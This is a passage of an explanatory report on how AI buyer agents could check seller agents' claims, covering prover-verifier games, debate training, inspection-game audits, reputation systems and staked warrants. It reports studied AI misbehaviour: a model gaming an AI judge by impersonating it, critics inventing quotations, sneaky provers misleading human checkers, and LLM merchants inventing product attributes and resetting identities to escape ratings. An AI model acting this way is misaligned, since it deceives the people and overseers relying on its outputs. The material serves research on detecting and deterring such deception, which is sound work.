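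In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors also had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimized ones.

As training with the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If that result is right, a sales pitch that has evolved to deceive a buyer agent may also deceive the shopper who reviews the agent's advice.

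The game produced readable solutions but only about half the accuracy gain of training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, tries to make a wrong one convincing.

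The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game. These were small, older models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the model in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

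An advising agent could divide the work the same way, with one model deciding whether the battery claim is true and another explaining the verdict to the shopper. However, the translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the shopper would then get a well-written argument for a bad purchase.

### More than one message

The prover in all these games sends a single message, but a buyer agent can ask follow-up questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studied games in which neural networks learn to hold a longer exchange. A single message limits the verifier to problems in NP, which one written certificate can settle. In theory, several rounds of questions let it verify problems in PSPACE, the class that debate reaches by using two opponents.

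Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the proof by Anil and colleagues relies on restricting the players' strategies. Without these restrictions, the players can be in equilibrium even though the check is unsound, and a sound check need not be an equilibrium. They designed a new protocol to overcome this problem and tested their methods on a network-comparison task and a code-checking task.

### Training against a judge

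Games with helpful and sneaky provers need many examples with known answers. Where these are lacking, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, but the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic can prevent this.

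A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection to the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained directly on them.

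Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, used authoritative language and declared that problems were flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

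With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 percentage points, closing 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The evidence is limited because there were only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results.

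The lasting accuracy is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned more quickly to fool the judge. When the proposer could answer the critic, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critic. The extra turn didn't help the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found for debate without training.

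### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge was biased towards longer answers, so the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy would then collapse. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

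Even with the limits, the critic conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. Its usual instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on votes against the solution. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Proposers again became more accurate, but critics learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used had already mastered most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' model still had much to learn about both solving and criticizing. The two experiments also used different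 models and problems, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results for the judge.

A misleading critic matters less in these experiments than it would in a real purchase. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and use only the proposer's first answer. They accept that the critic may lie during training if this makes the proposer more accurate. A buyer agent acts as the critic or the judge, so its principal would act on any spurious objections it learned to raise.

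Another of their experiments is closer to a buyer agent's job. They trained the critic on true answers against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy. When it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict instead, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. Training an agent to decide may therefore be easier than training one to advise, since an adviser also has to persuade somebody.

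### A training set-up for shopping

A developer could combine parts of these experiments to train a buyer agent. The developer would start with records of several thousand refurbished laptops, including the measured battery capacity, the installed memory and the parts that technicians had replaced. A scoring program would hide these facts from the buyer agent, which could learn about a laptop only by questioning the seller, consulting simulated outside sources or paying for a test.

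Simulated seller agents would know the facts about their laptops. Honest sellers would earn rewards when the buyer agent accepted their true claims, and dishonest sellers when it accepted their false ones. Both groups should sell similar laptops and write in similar styles. Otherwise, the buyer agent might learn to recognize what Anil and colleagues call a "tell", such as a phrase that only the dishonest sellers use, instead of learning to check the laptop's features, such as its battery.

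The buyer agent's reward should depend on whether its decision fits the facts, not on whether it wins the argument. Suppose half of the claims are false, and the agent gains 40 points if it buys when the claim is true and loses 60 if it buys when the claim is false. Accepting every claim would lose 10 points per laptop on average, and rejecting every claim would earn nothing. Now suppose that using the earlier battery test, which 95% of good batteries and 20% of bad ones pass, deducts 2 points. An agent that tests every laptop and buys only those that pass would earn 11 points per laptop on average. It would therefore have a reason to test and to trust sellers whose laptops pass.

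The developer would then alternate between training the sellers and training the buyer agent. It would freeze the buyer agent, train dishonest sellers until the buyer agent accepted their false claims, and add those conversations to the buyer agent's next round of training. Freezing the buyer agent before training the sellers approximates the order that Anil and colleagues recommend, in which sellers respond to a fixed method of checking.

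The developer should run the final test on products and seller models that were not used in training. It should also train a new dishonest seller against the finished buyer agent, with more computing power than the earlier sellers had. Kirchner and colleagues used a similar measure when they counted the training steps an attacker needed to find a weakness.

This design depends on the quality of the facts, and real facts about replaced parts are much more expensive to collect than battery measurements. A developer could invent them, but the buyer agent would then learn how the simulator's author imagines dishonest refurbishers behave.

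### Average success and soundness

A buyer agent could do very well in this training and still lack soundness. Suppose it meets 1,000 dishonest selling strategies equally often, and one always fools it while the others never do. It would accept only 0.1% of false claims in training, but if dishonest sellers discovered that strategy and copied it, the agent could accept nearly all of their false claims. Real sellers can also keep training their agents to win customers after the buyer agent's training ends.

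Hammond and Adam-Day describe this as the difference between average and worst-case loss. Most machine learning minimizes average loss. In their example of a model that checks computer code, minimizing it produces a checker that is usually right about new code, even if the prover can sometimes fool it. Training for low worst-case loss aims for a checker that is unlikely to be fooled by any code.

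The proofs about prover-verifier games don't close this gap, because they describe exact equilibria and training finds approximate ones at best. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find.

Sellers may also be able to exploit the same weakness in a buyer agent across many products. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions. A phrase that misleads a buyer agent about laptops might therefore mislead it about blenders too.

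Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain that a real guarantee requires every check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the other side says. In their example, an organizer checks a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, draws one at random and compares it with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the organizer checks correctly, a faulty schedule has at least a 1% chance of failing, however persuasive the model that wrote it.

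The same method could test a dealer's claim that at least 95% of the laptops in a large warehouse have good batteries. If the claim is false, each randomly chosen laptop has a more than 5% chance of failing. But a laptop could also fail when the claim is true, because up to 5% of the batteries may be bad. The simplest version of the method, which rejects a claim after one failure, therefore suits the stricter claim that every battery is good. If at least 5% are bad, 59 randomly chosen laptops will all pass less than 5% of the time. If only one battery is bad, the tests will probably miss it.

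Adding tests also raises the chance of rejecting an honest dealer. If the dealer's agent mishandles one request in 100, and each mistake counts as a failure, it will pass all 59 tests only about 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate both error rates when deciding how long a review should be. They also allow for mistakes by the person doing the checks. If that person gets one check in ten wrong, the number of passes needed rises from 59 to 66.

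A trained language model can't replace the random draw in this calculation, because nobody knows the highest rate at which a new seller could get false claims past it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model questioned another model's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Its verdicts were close to chance because it did not know enough about the subjects to recognize errors.

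Zhang and colleagues combine random checks with questions that respond to the conversation. In each round, the verifier makes a random check with a fixed probability and otherwise asks whatever seems most useful. If half of the rounds in the warehouse example were random checks, the dealer would have to pass 119 rounds instead of 59 for the same guarantee. The trained agent could use the other rounds to follow up on suspicious answers and might catch more errors, though the guarantee wouldn't depend on it.

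This guarantee requires a complete list of things to check and evidence that the seller can't forge. The sale of a warehouse of batteries can meet both conditions if the buyer's side controls the tests. The buyer agent must rely on its trained judgement alone when the item is a single laptop with no repair records, because that sale can't meet both conditions.

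## What automated auditing costs and deters

Every check takes time or money, so a buyer agent has to decide how often to check sellers' claims. It can check some claims and let the risk of discovery discourage lies in the rest, as a ticket inspector does on a train. The outcome depends on the audit rate (the share of claims that the buyer's side checks) and the detection rate (the share of checked false claims that the check exposes).

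### When lying stops paying

Suppose a refurbisher is selling a laptop with a worn battery. The refurbisher can fit a new battery for $20, truthfully claim 90% capacity and make a $10 profit, or keep the old battery, falsely claim 90% capacity and make $30. If the buyer's side catches the lie, the refurbisher earns nothing from the sale and loses $50, perhaps by forfeiting a stake or losing later customers.

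Let *H* be the honest profit, *G* the profit from an undetected lie and *F* the loss from a detected one. With an audit rate of *q* and a detection rate of *d*, the chance of catching a given lie is *qd*. Lying therefore earns (1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdF* on average, while honesty earns *H*. Lying stops paying when

*qd* > (*G* − *H*) / (*G* + *F*).

In this example, the right-hand side is 20/80, or 25%. The battery test from earlier has a detection rate of 80%, because 20% of bad batteries pass it. The buyer's side therefore has to test more than 25%/80%, or about 31%, of laptops.

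If the refurbisher loses only the sale, *F* is zero and the audit rate must exceed about 83% to deter lying. The lost sale is the only penalty when a lone buyer agent catches a lie, tells nobody and buys elsewhere. If the agent's test also missed more than a third of bad batteries, lying would pay even when the agent tested every laptop.

### How much auditing buyers choose

Suppose an undetected lie costs the buyer $50, a test costs *k*, and a test catches a false claim with probability *d*. If a share *x* of claims are false, a test saves the buyer 50*dx* on average. When this is more than *k*, every buyer tests, so no refurbisher wants to lie. But when nobody lies, testing wastes money, so buyers stop and lying becomes profitable again.

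The two sides are in equilibrium when a test saves exactly what it costs, which happens when *x* = *k*/(50*d*). The share of false claims is then 12.5% with a $5 test and 1.25% with a 50-cent test. In both cases, buyers test about 31% of laptops, the rate at which refurbishers earn the same whether they lie or are honest.

Economists call this an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a general version in which an inspection may fail to catch an offender. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the game's best-known paradox, that each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. Cheaper tests reduce lying but not the audit rate, because the refurbisher's profits don't depend on what the buyer pays for a test. A larger penalty reduces only the audit rate. If *F* rose from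 $50 to $130, buyers would test about 16% of laptops instead of 31%, but 12.5% of claims would still be false.

Cheaper tests still benefit buyers. When the price of a test drops from $5 to 50 cents, the average combined cost of lies and tests falls from $6.25 to about 63 cents per laptop.

Real agents may not settle at this equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large groups, the rates of crime and inspection circled the equilibrium without reaching it. In smaller groups, chance eventually eliminated one of the strategies. Crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they were in between.

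In the simulation, when inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens, the result depended on the initial amount of crime. If there was too little to make inspection worthwhile, inspectors stopped inspecting and everyone became a criminal. Buyer agents might similarly stop testing when sellers rarely lie, just before lying spreads. But a strategy that died out in the simulation could never return, whereas a company could restore testing with a software update.

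### Committing to audit

Buyers do better if they can commit to an audit rate. If they could credibly promise to test 32% of laptops, no refurbisher would gain by lying. At $5 per test, this would cost buyers $1.60 per laptop, compared with $6.25 without commitment. The refurbisher would earn $10 on average either way.

But every test would then confirm the claim, apart from the occasional false alarm, so each buyer would be tempted to skip the test and save the $5. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* finds the same problem in lending. If a financier cannot commit to checking an entrepreneur's returns, the entrepreneur does best to misreport them some of the time. In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), the party that may audit also designs the contract, and it audits more often when it cannot commit than when it can.

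Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies contracts between two parties when one has an uncertain income that the other can verify only at a cost. If a given report must either always or never lead to a check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender checks only if the borrower reports having too little to pay it. The same logic suggests that a buyer agent should audit claims that benefit the seller, but doesn't need to audit a refurbisher's admission that a battery is at 60%.

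Townsend also showed that random checks can improve on this contract. If a report of low income always leads to a check and a liar loses everything, a borrower with a high income strictly prefers to tell the truth. The lender can therefore save money by making checks slightly less likely, without tempting the borrower to lie. Later, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), Border and Sobel chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people under-reporting their wealth, and Estornell and colleagues studied how to use a limited audit budget when misreporting carries a fine.

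A further problem with a fixed number of audits is that the supplier can see when the buyer has used them all, and is then free to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this problem for uses such as arms control. Suppose a buyer has one inspection for four deliveries, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from a successful one. The buyer should inspect the first delivery with a probability of 20%. While the inspection remains unused, the probability rises to 25% for the second delivery, 33% for the third and 100% for the fourth. If the buyer can commit to this schedule, the supplier behaves honestly as long as the inspection remains unused. Testing each delivery with the same fixed probability avoids the problem, although the buyer can't know in advance how many tests it will pay for.

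Software might make commitment easier, since a company can write an audit rule into a buyer agent and prevent users from skipping individual tests. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) presents a similar idea about tax audits. If a government hands its audits to a manager whose pay depends on simple public totals, it can do as well as if it had fully committed to them, which it can't do by keeping control and making promises about the same totals.

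Sellers also have to believe that the agent will follow its audit rule. Some models, such as the one in *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), assume that a contract can specify the probability of an audit. But Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that it is extremely difficult to monitor whether someone is following a random audit policy. Public coins, the visible random choices used in some interactive proofs, would help. For example, the agent could test a laptop whenever the last two digits of the next day's lottery number are between 00 and 31, and anyone could later confirm that it had run the required tests.

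### Random audits between two AI agents

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits with two agents built on GPT-4.1. A trader proposed a financial transaction, and a risk manager approved or rejected it. In one version, the trader also submitted structured claims, such as whether the transaction was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager sometimes compared these claims with the true values. Each setting ran for 200 rounds and was repeated five times.

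With the structured claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of transactions that followed the rules but came close to a limit, compared with at most about 9% without the claims. This difference is partly a result of the design, because the rules required the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that had no checkable claims.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Bańka and Chudziak derive a condition like the one above for when lying becomes unprofitable. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, the chance of detection has to reach 33% if an approved bad transaction is worth 1 to the trader and the penalty is 2, and 67% if the gain is 2 and the penalty is 1. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so lying should have been profitable in both settings. Yet bad transactions made up only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals. With the first set of payoffs, they stayed below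 1% even without audits.

The expected penalty therefore can't explain most of the trader's good behaviour. GPT-4.1 may tend to report such values correctly unless it has a stronger reason not to. But Bańka and Chudziak report more deception without audits when temptation was high, so audits may still have had some effect.

They also found that checking one randomly chosen claim kept bad approvals about as low as checking all four (0.6% compared with 1.0%). But the single checks hardly ever found a problem, while 26% of the full audits did. The full audits may have caught inconsistencies between claims, which checking a single claim can't reveal. A buyer agent might learn more by comparing a battery's stated capacity with its age and number of charging cycles than by checking any one of them alone.

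### What a check costs

These models take the cost of a check as given, and Bańka and Chudziak chose the value they used, so the models don't establish what a buyer agent would really pay. Rough assumptions show how much the cost depends on the claim. Looking up a laptop's memory costs 5 cents if a model reads and writes 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at $5 per million tokens. Having a technician open the laptop to inspect the fan might cost $35. The table applies the earlier equilibrium to each check, assuming that each catches 80% of lies and that an undetected lie costs the buyer $50.

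| Check | Assumed cost | False claims in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the memory | $0.05 | 0.1% |
| Testing the battery remotely | $5 | 12.5% |
| Opening the laptop | $35 | 87.5% |

If the check cost more than $40, no buyer would pay for it and every refurbisher would lie. This prediction is extreme because some sellers are honest even when lying is profitable. But it shows why an agent that makes lookups almost free may have little effect on claims that can be checked only by opening the device.

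Lookups may not stay so cheap. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. They also warn of congestion, such as when AI-written job applications flood employers. Test requests could flood sellers in the same way. If 1,000 buyer agents each asked 50 refurbishers for a live battery test, the refurbishers would have to run 50,000 tests to sell 1,000 laptops. An agent that chooses a laptop first and then decides at random whether to test it would create much less work for sellers.

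False alarms make testing more expensive. The earlier battery test wrongly fails 5% of good batteries. If rejecting a good laptop costs the buyer $20 because the next-best offer is worse, these errors add an average of $1 to the cost of testing a good laptop. The equilibrium share of false claims then rises from 12.5% to 14.6% with a $5 test, and from 1.25% to 3.7% with a 50-cent test. Even a free test would leave 2.4% of claims false, because buyers who expected fewer false claims than that would not use it.

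False alarms cost honest sellers money too. An honest refurbisher whose battery fails the test would lose its $10 profit and pay the $50 penalty. Buyers now need to test about 33% of the time to deter lying, and at that rate false alarms would cost honest refurbishers an average of 98 cents per laptop, almost a tenth of their profit. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification games, observes that avoiding false alarms is clearly in both players' interest.

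One remedy is to punish the refurbisher only if the battery fails a second test. If the errors in the two tests are independent, false alarms cost honest refurbishers only about 6 cents per laptop. But a bad battery that fails the first test may pass the second, so buyers have to audit about 39% of laptops to deter lying.

### Cheap search and scarce verification

Economists disagree about how much AI will reduce the cost of checking. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to provide thorough due diligence at almost no additional cost in markets such as real estate. An agent can read every review and compare every option, while a person has to take shortcuts. It can also draw on millions of past transactions, which would give someone who buys a house once a decade the bargaining power of a professional.

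Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to become the bottleneck because AI is making tasks very cheap to carry out, while people have limited time and experience for checking the results. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the feedback time and divided by the checker's experience. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, which is milliseconds for an error in code and years for a venture capital investment. They count the whole wait as a cost because somebody is responsible for a hidden mistake until it shows.

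They study people who oversee the work of AI systems, rather than buyers who check sellers, but feedback time also helps explain why some product claims are expensive to verify. Feedback comes soonest for inspection claims, later for experience claims, and may never come for credence claims. The view of Shahidi and colleagues therefore fits inspection claims best, and the view of Catalini and colleagues fits credence claims best. Experience claims fall in between. A remote battery test makes one such claim cheaper to verify, but no lookup can show how quiet a blender will sound in the buyer's kitchen.

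The two views also differ on what AI can contribute to the check. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence if both systems make the same mistakes. In the inspection game, suppose a buyer agent reviews battery reports for 50 cents each, and its developers believe it detects 80% of false ones. If the seller agent runs on the same model and has learned to exploit its blind spots, the true detection rate might be 20%. Lying would then be profitable even if buyer agents reviewed every report, because the chance of detection would never reach the 25% needed to deter it.

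Catalini and colleagues suggest lowering the cost of verification with tamper-evident records of how a product or piece of work was made. They expect buyers to pay more for goods with such records. This could work for the battery if the diagnostic program signed its own readings and the refurbisher could not alter them. It would help much less with a repair log, because the refurbisher writes it.

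They also predict that checkers will have to sample as the volume of AI work grows. Sampling can make even expensive checks affordable. A company that buys 200 laptops from one refurbisher could have a technician open 10 of them for $350, or $1.75 per laptop bought. If the refurbisher had skipped the promised repairs on a fifth of the laptops, the technician would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of those. A shopper who buys one laptop can't do this unless many shoppers share the cost.

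### One audit for many buyers

When buyers don't share their agents' findings, each pays for the same information. If 100 buyer agents each spend $5 to investigate the same refurbisher, they spend $500 in total, when one could have spent $5 and shared the result. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific publishing, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning.

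But each buyer would rather let someone else pay. Suppose a $5 check is worth $10 to every buyer, whoever carries it out, and buyers decide independently whether to run it. With two buyers, each checks half the time in equilibrium, so there is a 25% chance that nobody does. With 100 buyers, this chance rises to about 50%, because each relies on the other 99. Cutting the price of the check to 50 cents lowers the chance that none of the 100 buyers runs it to about 5%.

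Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about companies that deploy AI systems. Each company pays the full cost of its own verification, but much of the benefit goes to others through shared tools and safety knowledge. Companies therefore verify too little, and even less when they bear only a small part of the harm from a failure.

A refurbisher could solve this problem by paying for one check that every buyer can rely on. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) analyses when a seller would do so. Suppose a trustworthy certificate for 100 laptops costs $300. It would save buyers $500 in separate tests and prevent five false alarms that would each lose the refurbisher $10 in profit. The certificate is worth $550 in total, but the refurbisher gets only $50 of that. The refurbisher won't pay $300 unless it can charge at least $2.50 more for each certified laptop. So a missing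 certificate doesn't prove that checking is technically impossible or that the refurbisher has something to hide.

More expensive testing can make sellers more or less eager to provide certificates, depending on how buyers respond. A laptop refurbisher gains more from a certificate if buyers start refusing untested laptops, but may gain less if they buy without testing.

### Who should run the audits

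Buyer agents could publish their test results for one another. This would save money and increase the penalty for lying. A refurbisher that loses five later customers because of a published test forgoes $50 in honest profit, enough to lower the necessary audit rate from 83% to 31%. But a dishonest refurbisher could publish fake passes for its own laptops, and a competitor could publish fake failures. The results would need evidence that the test took place, such as a reading signed by the diagnostic program. Agents would still have an incentive to read other agents' results without contributing any.

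Consumer organisations such as Which? in Britain and Consumer Reports in the United States buy products and test them. When they buy anonymously, the seller cannot prepare a special unit for the test. Their income depends partly on publishing tests, so they have a reason to continue even when most products pass. This makes their commitment to testing more believable than an individual buyer's. Their results are most useful for new products, where one unit is much like the next. Testing one refurbished laptop reveals little about another, but an organisation could buy 10 laptops from the same refurbisher, open them and report on its repairs. The refurbisher might improve its work just before a known round of tests or become less careful afterwards, so the organisation should choose the dates at random.

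A platform that hosts many sellers can charge a small fee on every sale to pay for audits, so buyers cannot leave the cost to others. It also sees returns and complaints from all its customers and can remove dishonest sellers. If removal costs the refurbisher $370 in future profit, the platform needs to test only about 6% of laptops to deter lying. At $5 per test, that costs 31 cents per laptop sold.

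The platform's interests match the buyer's less clearly than a consumer organisation's do. If it earns a commission on every sale, it profits from laptops with worn batteries until returns and lost customers cost it more than those commissions. Relying on a single auditor also helps dishonest sellers, because a trick that fools the platform's test reaches all its customers. Buyer agents could reduce both risks by testing a few laptops themselves and publicly reporting any that the platform wrongly passed.

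## Staked claims, proof and recourse

A dishonest refurbisher expelled from a platform loses future profit only if it can't come back the next day under another name. Bad reviews have the same weakness. A penalty is harder to escape if the seller has put up the money before the sale, or if the business behind the seller agent can be held legally responsible. In both cases, the buyer's side needs a record of what the seller claimed.

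### Reputation and disposable names

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as an asset that brings in business. A seller can preserve its reputation by being honest, or cash it in by cheating the customers who currently trust the seller and then starting again.

Suppose an established refurbisher sells 20 laptops a week at an honest profit of $10 each. Lying about the batteries would add $20 per laptop, or $400 a week. If a new name would sell only five laptops a week for the first ten weeks, starting again under that name costs $1,500 in honest profit, so staying honest is more profitable than a week of lying. If buyers come to trust the new name within two weeks, starting again costs only $300, and lying pays. A better reputation also increases the number of customers the seller can cheat at once, so it doesn't remove this temptation.

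Starting again is especially easy on payment systems where anyone can create an agent identity without linking it to a real person or company. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language models. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an identity's share of positive votes fell below 30%, the operator replaced the identity with a new one that started at 80%.

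Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest identities' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%. The buyer models did not use this difference systematically. With nine dishonest identities, the operator took 10% to 17% of all revenue, far less than its share of the sellers. Buyers therefore avoided many of the bad cars, but they also bought less from everyone. Bids per round dropped from about ten with three dishonest identities to six with nine. The generous starting rating also helped the operator. A lower starting rating would make a new identity less valuable, but it would also hold back honest newcomers.

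Platforms could make ratings harder to exploit. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that model merchants under competitive pressure invented product attributes at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. They designed a rating penalty for platforms that see complaints but can't check claims. The penalty starts only when complaints exceed roughly the level that mistaken customers would produce, about 7.5% in their simulation. It is harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinize them less and so miss more of their lies.

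The penalty protected simulated consumers without hurting honest sellers. But it works only if some deceived buyers find out and complain, so it does little about credence claims, which buyers can't verify even after purchase.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating sellers based on payments instead of reviews. A seller's rating depends on its links to businesses and buyers that the person choosing a seller already trusts, so even many fake customers without such links should count for little. In tests with real payment data and simulated attackers, these ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method. However, the payments averaged only about 9 cents, and a payment shows that somebody bought the product, not that its description was true.

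### How a warrant works

A warrant attaches the penalty to the claim instead of the seller's name. Suppose the refurbisher's agent stakes $50 on the claim that a laptop's battery holds at least 90% of its original capacity. The platform holds the money and marks the claim as warranted. The buyer pays for the laptop and tests the battery after delivery. If the battery fails the test, the buyer pays a small fee to challenge the claim, and a judge examines the evidence. If the claim is false, the buyer receives the $50. If it is true, or if nobody challenges it in time, the refurbisher gets the money back.

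The refurbisher gains nothing by changing its name after the sale, because the platform already has the stake. The penalty also doesn't depend on future sales, so it works even on a seller's last day in business.

The claim has to be precise enough to judge. A warrant on "battery at 90%" would only have left the judge to settle the earlier dispute over the replacement battery. A claim of "at least 54 watt-hours on a full charge" would leave much less to argue about.

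Honest sellers bear some of the cost. If a refurbisher stakes $50 on each of 100 laptops for a month and borrows at 12% a year, the stakes cost it 50 cents per laptop. Gatta and colleagues make the general point that a larger stake reduces the incentive to cheat but can make honest business more expensive.

### TruthMarketTwin

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could make a high-quality product for $4 or a low-quality one for $2 and advertise either as high quality. The simulation fixed prices at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality products were worth $12 to a buyer and low-quality ones $4.

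Buyers learned the true quality after paying and then rated the seller. In one version of the market, ratings were the only safeguard. In the other, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could challenge a staked claim for $1.

An honest high-quality sale earns the seller $4. An undetected lie earns $6, and a successfully challenged lie loses $2. If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of warranted lies, a lie earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than $4 when *p* is above one quarter. A challenge costs the buyer $1 and pays $8 if it succeeds, so the buyer has reason to challenge when the chance of a lie is above one in eight.

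The one-quarter threshold comes from comparing one lie with one honest sale. But each seller had $18 per round to spend on production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. If the stakes don't use up this budget, a seller that lies about nine low-quality products earns more than one that honestly sells four high-quality ones, unless buyers challenge at least about 53% of the lies.

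The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

| Outcome per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Both sides earned more with warrants because an honest high-quality sale creates $8 of value, while a counterfeit creates only $2. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the number of counterfeits varied a lot between runs. In another set of runs with ratings only, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits.

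The profits also cast doubt on the explanation. The 14 remaining counterfeits earned their sellers $84, exactly $6 each, so no seller lost a stake on them unless the totals leave out forfeited stakes. Either the sellers posted no warrant on these products or the buyers did not challenge them.

Every listed product sold, with or without a warrant, so a seller interested only in profit would have lied without staking anything, but GPT-4o mostly didn't. When warrants were available, its written reasoning dealt more with product quality and truthful marketing, and less with repairing a damaged rating. The rules seem to have changed its behaviour without anyone paying the penalty, though a model more focused on profit might respond differently.

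Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about ways to exploit the system. All said they would sell low-quality products in a final round, and 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. These answers overstate what the sellers planned, because each question described the temptation and offered only two options. But sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run.

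In further runs, the sellers received a message about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Compared with ratings alone, warrants reduced the average number of counterfeits from 7.4 to 0 after the message about fees and from 9.6 to 1 after the message about debt. Under the price war, warrants reduced the average only from 9.8 to 8.0, although buyers and sellers still earned more with them.

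Lei and colleagues attribute this weakness to thinner profit margins. But the prices in the simulation never changed, so the sellers only read about a price war. A real price cut wouldn't change the one-quarter threshold either, because it reduces the profit from honest and dishonest sales by the same amount. The result may therefore reflect GPT-4o's reaction to talk of competition more than how warrants work when margins are thin.

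### People as buyers

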